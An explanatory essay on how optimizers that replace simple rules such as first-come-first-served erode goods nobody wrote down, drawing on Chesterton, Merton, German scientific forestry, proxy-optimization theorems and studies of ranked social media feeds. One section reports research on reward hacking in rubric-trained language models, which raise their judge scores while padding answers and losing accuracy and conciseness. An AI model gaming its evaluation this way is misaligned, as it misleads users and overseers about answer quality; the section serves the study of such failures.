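# How replacing simple rules with optimizers erodes values the rules protected by accident

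## Simple rules and the goods they protect unintentionally

Hospitals, websites, bus companies and public offices use simple rules to allocate much of what they offer. The newest post goes on top, whoever arrives first is served first, and colleagues take turns. Many institutions have replaced such rules with systems that pick whatever scores best on some measure, and the measure often improves. Sometimes people then discover that the old rule also provided a benefit that nobody had written down, and that the new system doesn't provide it.

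A clinic's telephone line shows how this happens. Suppose three patients are on hold when the clinic opens. The one who rang first needs ten minutes of the receptionist's time, and the other two need two minutes each. If the receptionist answers in order, they wait zero, ten and twelve minutes, an average of a little over seven. The clinic then installs software that estimates the length of each call from the patient's record and puts the short calls first. The two quick callers now wait zero and two minutes and the first caller waits four, so the average falls to two. The clinic's monthly chart shows a large improvement, and the two quick callers do benefit.

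The patient with the long call has lost only four minutes. But on a busy morning, new short calls keep coming in, and each goes ahead of him. He may well be old, need an interpreter, or have several health problems. When the receptionist answered calls in order, he got his turn however long his call would take, and he could tell that nobody was skipping him because a recording told him he was third in line, then second. Probably no one at the clinic chose to answer calls in order for his sake, and the telephone system may simply have come that way.

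First come, first served is a *simple rule*, a procedure that orders or allocates by one or two plain facts, such as arrival time or whose turn it is, without maximizing anything. The clinic's new software is an *optimizer*, a system that picks the option scoring highest on a stated objective. A scoring formula on paper counts too. The *objective* is the quantity an optimizer is meant to raise or lower, here the average wait. Average wait is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used as the objective in place of what people actually want, which at a clinic is presumably that patients get help before they get worse. The slow caller's secure place in the queue is an *unstated good*, something of value that a procedure protects although nobody recorded it as a purpose.

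### Chesterton's fence and Merton's latent functions

The best-known warning against clearing away old arrangements is in *The Thing*, a 1929 essay collection by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. A reformer wants to remove a fence or gate across a road because he sees no use in it. A more intelligent reformer tells him to "go away and think", and says he may be allowed to destroy it once he can come back and explain its use. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57* reproduces the passage.

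The reasoning behind the parable is short. Fences do not grow, so somebody built this one, and the builder presumably expected it to do somebody some good. Until the reformer knows what that good was, he cannot judge whether the reason was a sound one. Chesterton is setting an order of work here, and he leaves room for demolition: someone who learns the purpose may find that it was bad from the start, or went bad later, or that the fence no longer serves it. (The test can shade into a bias towards whatever happens to exist.)

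But the parable applies less widely than it might, because its fence was built by someone for a reason. Suppose the clinic's manager follows Chesterton's advice and asks the supplier why the clinic answers calls in order. She learns that it was the factory setting. That answer is true and complete, so she has passed Chesterton's test, but she still knows nothing about the patient with the long call.

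The American sociologist Robert K. Merton had terms for what she missed. In *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957), part of a book that first appeared in 1949, he separates people's motives for a practice from its consequences and points out that the two vary independently. A manifest function is a consequence that helps a person, group or society adapt and that people intended. A latent function also helps them adapt, but people neither intended it nor recognize it. His standard example is the Hopi rain ceremony. Meteorologists agree that it produces no rain, but it regularly gathers scattered members of the group for a common activity, which may help hold the group together.

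Merton also observed that social scientists almost always look for other effects when a ritual cannot achieve its stated aim, but are less likely to do so when a practice works. Most simple rules do achieve their aims. The queue visibly gets the phones answered, so people rarely ask what else it does. Merton says that when a firm brings in a new wage system, the managers want to know whether it raised output or reduced turnover, and a researcher who studies only that question will not find out how the system affected the workers' trade union.

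For about two and a half years, researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne works varied the lighting to measure its effect on production. Output rose in the test group whether they turned the light up or down, and it also rose in the control group. The researchers were measuring one intended effect and, at first, ignoring how the experiment itself changed the workers' relations with each other and with the people running the test room. They started a daily log of everything that happened in the room only after what one of their colleagues called "the illumination fiasco." A company that judges its new optimizer by the optimizer's own objective makes roughly the same mistake, because it measures the intended effect and can miss the others.

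Muller notes in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, however, that latent functions can be beneficial, harmful or mixed, and that one institution can serve some groups while it damages others. Merton thought it reasonable to start by assuming that a long-lived practice does more good than harm to someone, but he allowed that the beneficiaries might be a subgroup with the power to keep it going. So an observer has to show that there is a benefit and say who receives it. Elwell's *Merton on Structural Functionalism* highlights what Merton called a major theorem, that different arrangements can fulfil the same function. The clinic can therefore drop the queue and still keep what the queue protected, if it notices in time and finds another way to provide it.

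"Unstated good" differs slightly from "latent function". It covers only effects worth having, whether or not anyone has noticed them. The clinic's slower patients may know well how the queue helps them, even though that benefit isn't in any specification.

### The planted forests of Prussia and Saxony

A famous case of an optimizer replacing a simple rule involves no computers. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how German states used to manage their forests. Foresters divided the wood into roughly equal plots, one for each year they thought the trees needed to grow, and cut one plot a year. This rule served the treasury poorly because the maps were bad and the most valuable big trees were unevenly spread, so equal plots did not bring in equal money. By the late eighteenth century, felling, some of it unplanned, had also badly degraded many of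 the old oak and beech woods, and officials were worried about a shortage.

Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters in Prussia and Saxony developed a more exact way to measure the timber in a forest. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann's assistants walked through a sample plot in a line, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with the matching nail, and Beckmann subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number to count the trees of each size. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters used tables to convert the counts into a forecast of timber and revenue. The stated goal was the "greatest possible constant volume of wood."

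The foresters, who until then had only measured the forest, began to remake it to fit the tables. Crews cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce, which is hardy and grows fast, became the usual choice.

The scheme met its own objective. It reversed the decline in the wood supply, shortened the time from planting to felling and raised the return on the land, and foresters in France, Britain's colonies and the United States adopted it. The people who lived near the forests were the first to suffer. They had grazed animals there and taken leaves for fodder and thatch, branches for fencing and kindling, bark for medicines and tanning, and sap for resin, none of which the revenue figure had ever included. Much of the bird and insect life also disappeared, along with the dead trees and fallen branches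 it depended on.

Scott writes that damage to the timber itself took much longer to appear. One crop of spruce could need eighty years to mature, and the first crop grew very well. He argues that it was living off soil the old mixed forest had built up, and that without litter and dead wood, nothing was rebuilding that soil. According to a forestry account he quotes, the damage took about a century to appear, and production eventually fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. German foresters tried to replace some of what was missing by hanging nest boxes where there had been hollow trees and raising ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after. Scott calls the results mixed.

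The evidence for this last part of the story is weaker than its fame suggests. Evans, a forester who reviewed the evidence on successive tree crops, mentions reports from the 1920s of sickly second- and third-crop spruce in lower Saxony, but he found few demonstrable cases anywhere of widespread decline, apart from dieback caused by pollution and disease. A review for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, adds that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem in Germany. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) reports that spruce and beech stands on the region's oldest experimental plots now put on 10 to 30 percent more volume than in 1960. This does not prove that the monocultures did no harm, because Pretzsch and colleagues attribute the change mainly to warmer weather and longer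 growing seasons, which could hide the effect of poorer soil. A more recent study, *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends*, notes that severe droughts increasingly interrupt the higher growth.

Scott also says the word *Waldsterben*, forest death, entered German to describe the worst of the planted stands. The word had a different meaning during the national alarm over *Waldsterben* in the 1980s. Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) blamed sulphur from power stations and refineries, and reported firs withering even in a carefully kept mixed wood in Bavaria.

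So the forests are good evidence that the peasants lost their fodder and firewood, regardless of how the spruce grew later. They are weak evidence that the scheme defeated its own objective, which is doubtful outside particular districts. In an *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State*, published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, Scott says he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against bureaucratic planning.

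### Six ways a simple rule protects something

The rule of cutting one plot a year protected the peasants' fodder by accident. A forester who followed it had no need to know what grew under the trees on the other plots, and no reason to pay anyone to clear it. Other simple rules protect things in other ways, of which there are at least six.

1. The rule ignores information. A receptionist who answers in order does not look at a caller's age, address or history of complaints, so none of these can move the caller down the line.
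2. It leaves slack, meaning time, staff or capacity that goes unused in normal conditions and is available when something goes wrong. Nobody has squeezed the idle minutes out of the morning, and they absorb the day when two receptionists are ill.
3. It lets decisions vary. If ten clinics each use their own judgement, they make different mistakes, and a patient whom one of them turns away can try the next.
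4. It costs effort per case. When every letter or inspection takes somebody an hour, nobody can send a million letters or inspect everyone.
5. Anyone can check it easily. A person standing in a queue can see someone push in, and needs no access to records to object.
6. It involves people who can refuse. A clerk whom a manager tells to do something cruel or illegal may say no, or may tell someone outside.

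Few rules do all six, and the same feature can also do harm. For example, the receptionist who ignores a caller's history also ignores his heart attack last month.

### Forgotten purposes, side benefits and empty habits

People who defend an old rule tend to confuse three situations. In the first, the rule had a purpose that its makers knew and their successors forgot. Chesterton's fence fits this case best, and people can recover the purpose by checking the files or asking someone who was there. In the second, the rule has a benefit that nobody intended, like the slow caller's place in the queue. No file will mention this benefit, so people have to find it by watching what the rule does and asking those it affects. In the third, the rule is a habit that protects nothing.

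The historian Elting Morison (1950) tells a story about the last of these, though he says only that he had heard it was true. Early in the Second World War, the British hitched an old field gun to trucks for use in coastal defence. A time-and-motion expert filmed the crew and saw that just before each shot, two of the men stopped and stood at attention for three seconds. He could not explain this, so he showed the film to an old artillery colonel, who was also puzzled until he watched it again. "They are holding the horses," the colonel said. Asking about the drill, as Chesterton would advise, revealed that it had once served a good purpose and that the purpose had disappeared when trucks replaced the horses.

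Morison's main subject is naval gunnery, where the old practice did protect the gunner's individual skill but still deserved to be replaced. Until 1898 a gunner at sea fixed the height of his gun and waited for the roll of the ship to bring the sights onto the target. Reaction times differed, so each man had to learn through long practice how early to press the firing button. Then a British captain changed the gearing so that a gunner could keep his gun on the target through the whole roll. In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old hulk 1,600 yards away and scored two hits in total. Six years later one gunner scored fifteen hits in a minute at the same range. The old method had made the good gunner what Morison calls an individual artist, while the new one needed only trained technicians. That was a real loss for the artists, but it didn't justify keeping a method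 that scored two hits in twenty-five minutes.

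## Why an optimizer uses up what its objective leaves out

The clinic's software sent the patient with the long call to the back of the line because the receptionist's time is limited. In the ten minutes his call takes, she can deal with five quick callers. Each time the software moves a quick caller ahead of him, the average wait falls and he loses a little more of the security that the old queue gave him. This can happen without anyone wishing him harm, because the objective includes the average wait but not his place in the queue, and both depend on the receptionist's time.

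*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of competition mathematically. In the model, the world has L attributes that people value, and more of any attribute is always better. Raising an attribute uses up some of a shared resource, so the attributes cannot all be raised without limit. Each attribute also has a minimum. The designers give an optimizer an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and that increases whenever one of those J increases. The optimizer then changes the world bit by bit to raise the objective.

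Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out is at its minimum there. To prove this, suppose one of these attributes were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the optimizer could spend on an attribute that the objective includes. That would raise the objective, so the process could not have settled.

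This does not yet prove that anyone is worse off, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. If the clinic's patients cared a great deal about short waits and very little about a secure place in the queue, they might welcome the trade.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimization does harm. First, for any level of overall value, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead either to a state that the resource cannot support or to one below that level. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough to make life really bad before it reaches its minimum. Then, for any level of value, a low enough minimum guarantees that the optimizer ends up below that level, whichever J attributes the designers choose and whatever method the optimizer uses.

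Of all the possible states worth at least, say, 16 points, one scores highest on the objective. Removing a little of an unmentioned attribute from that state and spending the freed resource on a mentioned one raises the score further. No state worth 16 points or more scores that high, so the states that score highest of all must be worth less than 16 points, and a thorough optimizer will choose one of them.

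Diminishing returns are usually enough to limit the good states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell divide the value that a little more of an attribute adds by the amount of the resource it uses. The good states are limited if this ratio falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that total value and total resource use are sums across the attributes, and that the amount of the resource needed for a little more of any attribute never gets close to zero.

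### A feed that starts out newest-first

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a social media feed. The company cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of people's engagement (B), the diversity of what they see (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and overall value is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the company sets its optimizer to maximize A + B. Before the company used the optimizer, the feed was in chronological or random order, and diversity and well-being were high.

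Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can go below zero. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Their squares add up to exactly 100, so A and B can rise only if C or D falls. The table shows the feed as A and B rise together and C and D fall together.

| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Objective (A + B) | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
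| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Overall value at its highest | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Overall value back where it started | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Objective at its highest | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Overall value improves at first. Because the limit applies to squares, raising an attribute takes less from the others when it is low than when it is high. At the start, a small increase in A lowers C by only a seventh as much. When all four attributes reach 5, the trade is one for one, and when A is 7 and C is 1, a small increase in A lowers C by seven times as much. The objective rises by 12.14 in total. Overall value increases for the first two-thirds of that rise, then declines, and it drops below its starting level only in about the last 1 percent.

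A short pilot can therefore mislead even a company that runs it honestly. Suppose the company tries the new ranking for a month, and the objective rises half as far as it eventually will. Revenue and engagement are up, and a perfect survey of everything users care about would show an improvement from 16 to about 19.7. The company launches the ranking, and its engineers keep tuning it. The objective keeps rising even after overall value starts to fall, so the engineers would have to keep measuring diversity and well-being after the launch to notice the decline.

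The outcome also depends on where the feed starts and how far each attribute can fall. A feed that began with 5 of each attribute would lose value from the first step. If C and D couldn't fall below 2, the optimizer would finish at about 17.6, which is better than the feed it replaced. With a minimum of zero, the final loss is less than 2 points out of 16. The unlimited losses in the second theorem require an attribute that can keep getting worse indefinitely, as a community's well-being perhaps can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every possible pair of attributes in the objective eventually led to a loss.

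### Why employers often pay a fixed wage

Economists had already found much the same problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that many contracts pay a fixed wage, even when the employer could measure and reward output, because most jobs involve several tasks and a worker has limited attention to divide among them. If the employer rewards the task that is easy to measure, the worker takes attention away from the others. Opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores used this argument, expecting teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well.

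Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of the result for a builder who is remodelling someone's house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time. She can't measure his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice, and without these the job is worthless to her. The builder is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them. If she pays him a fixed price, he will divide them the way she asks. If she adds a bonus for speed, however small, he will spend them all on speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. Textbooks usually give workers' aversion to that risk as the reason for keeping bonuses small.

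Real builders probably don't switch so completely, and the collapse comes from assuming that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on another. A more general version of the model has two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first. The best bonus for the first task is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much harder each task gets as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task gets as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for the worker's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, sometimes to zero or below. When doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be if the tasks were unrelated.

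Fast-food chains fit this pattern. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants usually got no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee who lets the restaurant deteriorate loses part of his own investment, but a company manager with a large sales bonus would have much less reason to look after it.

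A simple rule resembles a fixed wage in this respect. A newest-first feed does not rank a post higher for provoking replies, so writers have little reason to sacrifice accuracy to get them.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the multitask result to AI. They assume that a system has finite resources and that its behaviour depends partly on its evaluation and partly on what its designers want. They prove that it will put less effort than an ideal system would into every aspect of quality that the evaluation doesn't cover. This theorem is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second one, because a system can fall short of the ideal on accuracy, say, and still be more accurate than whatever it replaced.

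### When the omitted goods survive

An optimizer puts at risk only those goods that compete with its objective for time, money, space or attention, because it can improve its result by trading them away. The clinic's software cannot shorten the average wait by leaking patients' records, so reordering the calls doesn't threaten confidentiality, even though the objective doesn't mention it.

Other omitted goods rise along with the objective. Pupils who learn to read for a test may also write better, and under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus is larger in such cases. Wang and Huang also consider cases where effort on an aspect of quality that the evaluation covers improves a related aspect that it doesn't. They argue that this reduces the neglect of the uncovered aspect but ends it only if the two move together perfectly. A proxy can also be wrong about the value of every option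 and do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every option's value by the same amount, which leaves the ranking correct and makes it safe to choose the highest scorer.

Most proxies are wrong by different amounts for different options, so how well optimizing them works depends largely on how extreme the errors can be. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error. The highest scores mostly belong to excellent options if true values are more prone to extremes than errors are, and to options the proxy badly overrates if errors are more prone to extremes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It finds that, in the settings it covers, strong optimization stays useful when true values have the greater extremes,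 and becomes useless or harmful as errors become more extreme.

These calculations are simpler if the error is independent of the true value, but that assumption is often unrealistic. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They find that dropping it doesn't change the kind of outcome when extremes are rare in both the true values and the errors. They also give an example in which only the errors are prone to extremes and too much optimization does harm.

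An optimizer can also stop in time. In the feed example, stopping anywhere before the last 1 percent leaves people better off than they were at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about very capable AI systems with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe and extreme competence leads to catastrophe, while the right limit on the system's capabilities gives valuable results. The difficulty is in finding the right limit, because the objective doesn't contain the information that would reveal it. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the objective at regular intervals.)

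### Tests in trained language models

Researchers can test these ideas on language models, because a common way to train them uses an explicit checklist. Each question comes with a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer. A second model, the judge, awards points for each criterion an answer meets, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rubric's criteria correspond to the J attributes in the objective, and anything else that makes an answer good is left out.

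Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions in this way and asked three stronger models to compare its answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and roughly one each for relevance and factual correctness.

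About 90 percent of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to getting facts right or leaving things out. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance helps explain the losses, but they describe their evidence as correlational. Their judges were AI models, which may share blind spots with the model that scored answers in training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger loss. Training raised a small model's rubric score on medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on clinician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case. One was that the answer should not bury its advice to seek care in a mass of text.

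Omission can't explain all of the loss, because the researchers recovered about a third of it without changing the wording of the criteria. They grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. When each criterion earns points separately, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras, such as a reminder to drink water. An optimizer can therefore neglect even something its objective mentions if other items are easier to satisfy. The researchers also trained the same model to imitate example answers instead of maximizing a score, and its result on the clinicians' criteria rose to 66.3.

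An optimizer can also erode a value that its objective includes but gives little weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a chat model on rubrics that included some criteria for conciseness. The total score kept rising while the conciseness score steadily fell, and the qualities that improved had much more weight in the rubrics.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of training lowered the score for appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Writing seems to be a case where the qualities an objective leaves out improve along with it. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that models may work added material into a piece of writing instead of tacking it on at the end.

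The experiments also differ in when the damage appears, which matters to anyone planning a pilot. Xia and colleagues' chat model won about 62 percent of comparisons on an outside test before training, 71 percent at its best, and an average of 67 percent over the last third of the run. By then it was past its peak but still better than at the start, like the feed between the second and third rows of the table. In a repeat of the medical training from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the decline came early, with the appropriateness score falling from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 training steps and ending at 23.8. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 84 questions kept out of training fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its training score rose.

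A longer pilot would help only if someone measured more than the training score. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a cheap, error-prone model as the judge during training, its scores peaked at or near the end of each run, but the stronger judges rated the trained model highest around the middle.

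## Social media feeds after engagement ranking replaced newest-first

Real platforms have made the same change as the imaginary feed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Twitter, now X, showed people the latest posts from the accounts they followed until 2016, when it introduced a ranked feed. Facebook has ranked posts for longer and has changed its formula many times. In 2020 Facebook worked with outside researchers to restore newest-first order for some of its users, and in 2023 X still let anyone choose it. Researchers have therefore been able to run the simple rule and the optimizer side by side, which institutions seldom do when they replace a rule.

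### How the two feeds order posts

A newest-first feed shows recent posts from the accounts a user follows, with the latest at the top. It ignores what a post says, how many people have liked it and what the user tends to click on, so two people who follow the same accounts see the same list.

*Engagement ranking* orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep reading. The software starts from a larger pool of posts, which on X includes some from accounts the user has never followed. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including retweeting a post, replying and lingering on it for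 at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts from highest total to lowest. Facebook's formula drew on at least 10,000 pieces of data for each decision, according to a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished.

A post's rank depends heavily on the weight given to each predicted reaction. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). Suppose a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and almost no chance of replying to it, but a 5 percent chance of liking a politician's insult and a 2 percent chance of replying to it. With one point for a like and 27 for a reply, the photograph scores about 0.20 and the insult scores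 0.59. The insult ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph.

Newest-first feeds are also biased, toward accounts that post often and at busy hours. An account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as much of the feed as one that posts once, and a good post from the middle of the night may be far down the list by breakfast. This gives anyone who wants attention a reason to post that way, and a reader who is tired of it can do little except unfollow the account.

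A newest-first feed ignores content, so nobody can get a better place in it by changing what a post says. Writers may still exaggerate to win followers or get their posts shared. Engagement ranking adds another reason to exaggerate, because a post that is likely to provoke replies is placed higher and seen by more people. Writers don't need to know the formula for this to affect them. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a loop in which people who want attention and status repeat whatever behaviour the ranking rewards, and the ranking then adapts to how people behave.

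### How publishers and parties responded to Facebook's 2018 formula

The best-documented example of this response comes from Facebook, which overhauled its ranking in January 2018. Facebook had dropped newest-first long before, so the case compares one optimizer with another, but it shows what writers do when the ranking rewards different things.

Facebook began to rank posts by how much "meaningful" interaction they were likely to cause. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reconstructed the change from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, for the Wall Street Journal. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that interacting with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. According to the documents, another reason was that comments, likes and reshares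 had been falling through 2017. The company measured its success with a points system in which a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30.

By that measure the change mostly worked. It slowed the fall in comments and, in most tests, raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in a company survey that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

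In the autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were now doing best. A post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." Political parties complained too. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, and attributed the change to the new formula. Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

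All of these people had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. The Washington Post article describes an outside analysis of the main Polish parties' pages that supports only part of their account. Before 2018 a mix of positive and negative posts did well, and afterwards negative posts were more likely to be widely shared. However, the opposition Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the fighting took place elsewhere. The reward for negative posts therefore seems to have grown, but it is less clear how many parties changed their behaviour in response.

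A later change to Facebook's ranking allows a better test. Newspapers often give the same article one headline in print and another online, and only the online one has to compete in a feed. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) matched print and online headlines from eleven major American newspapers between 2017 and 2024 and compared their wording with that of members of Congress. Online headlines were more politically slanted and more negative in tone. In July 2022 Facebook announced that it had reduced how much shares and comments counted in ranking political posts. The slant of online headlines then moved significantly closer to that of the print versions, but the difference in tone stayed the same.

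Print headlines make a good comparison because the articles are identical, so a change in the news can't easily explain the shift. Readers are also responsible for some of the slant, as Shen finds that they engage more with posts that match their own politics and with posts that are out of character for a newspaper. Shen estimates that Facebook's ranking nearly tripled the reward for slant compared with what readers' tastes alone would produce, and that about 90 percent of the extra online slant would disappear without this boost. Both estimates depend on a model of how readers, newspapers and Facebook behave, so they are less certain than the headline comparison.

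Facebook's attempts to fix its feed conflicted with the metric the feed was optimized for, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Its data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and early tests suggested that this would reduce false content. The company made the change for civic and health information in spring 2020, but according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook did gradually cut the weight of the angry emoji from five points to zero by October 2020. A year later, the far-right Polish party Confederation, whose emotional posts had done well under the formula, told the Washington Post it hadn't noticed much difference.

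### What people see in each feed

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to find out what ranking does for a reader. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten latest from the accounts that person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the person about every tweet.

Ranked tweets were angrier than those in the newest-first feed by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings varied. The difference rose to 0.75 for political tweets. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Comparing both feeds for the same person is a large advantage, because people who follow angry accounts would see anger in either one. Readers might misjudge a tweet's tone, but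 a language model that rated the same tweets gave broadly similar results.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to keep the normal ranked feed or get posts in newest-first order for three months during the 2020 American election. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the research team's summary from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that uncivil posts fell by 43 percent on Facebook under newest-first. They did not fall on Instagram. There is therefore good evidence that newest-first feeds are less hostile on Twitter and Facebook, but this isn't true of every platform.

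Under the newest-first feed, posts from untrustworthy sources also rose by 69 percent on Facebook and 22 percent on Instagram. Newest-first ordering ignores content, so it can't move an unreliable source down the page. For every thousand posts, a Facebook user saw roughly 14 fewer uncivil posts and 18 more from untrustworthy sources.

Newest-first feeds also show people much more traditional news, at least on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in the summer of 2023 in which some participants installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. News organizations supplied 26.7 percent of the posts in the newest-first feed and 11.3 percent in the ranked one. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27.3 percent, compared with 21.5) and from entertainment accounts (51.6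 percent, compared with 42.4).

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in the Twitter data that Milli and colleagues had collected. The analysis used 376 participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Six of the ten accounts that reached the most people in the newest-first feeds belonged to news organizations, including the Associated Press, the New York Times and Fox News. None of the six was in the top ten for the ranked feeds.

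This benefit may well come from newest-first's main fault, which is that it favours accounts that post often. News organizations publish all day, so they gain from it. Nobody designed Twitter's original feed to support journalism, and it would have done little for a newspaper that posted twice a day. Under ranking, the amount of news users see depends more on what the company wants at the time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024 (2025)* uses reactions to posts by shops, sports leagues and streaming services as a baseline, and attributes a drop in the visibility of news to Facebook's decisions.

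The evidence is mixed on another supposed benefit of newest-first feeds, exposure to a wider range of views. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent of the feed under newest-first, but posts from the opposite side also fell, from 20.7 to 18.7 percent. Posts from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences made up the difference. On Twitter, Efstratiou and colleagues found that the accounts people saw were more sharply divided by party in the newest-first feeds. This makes sense because people often choose to follow accounts on their own side.

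Newest-first feeds spread attention more evenly. The account of Elon Musk, who owned Twitter by then, appeared in the newest-first feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. Ranking also gave right-leaning accounts more exposure than left-leaning ones, but this advantage disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. This fits the idea that the ranking favors a style of writing that right-leaning accounts happened to use more.

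### Whether people want what ranking gives them

People use ranked feeds more. In the 2020 experiment, participants with the normal ranked feed spent 73 percent more time each day than the average American user. Those with newest-first spent 37 percent more, or about a fifth less time than the ranked group. Iyer notes that people with newest-first also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so they didn't spend all the time they saved on something better.

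When Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, ranked tweets scored slightly higher overall than newest-first tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the ranked ones scored lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Users therefore did not prefer the old feed overall. They seem to like most of what ranking selects but dislike its selection of political tweets.

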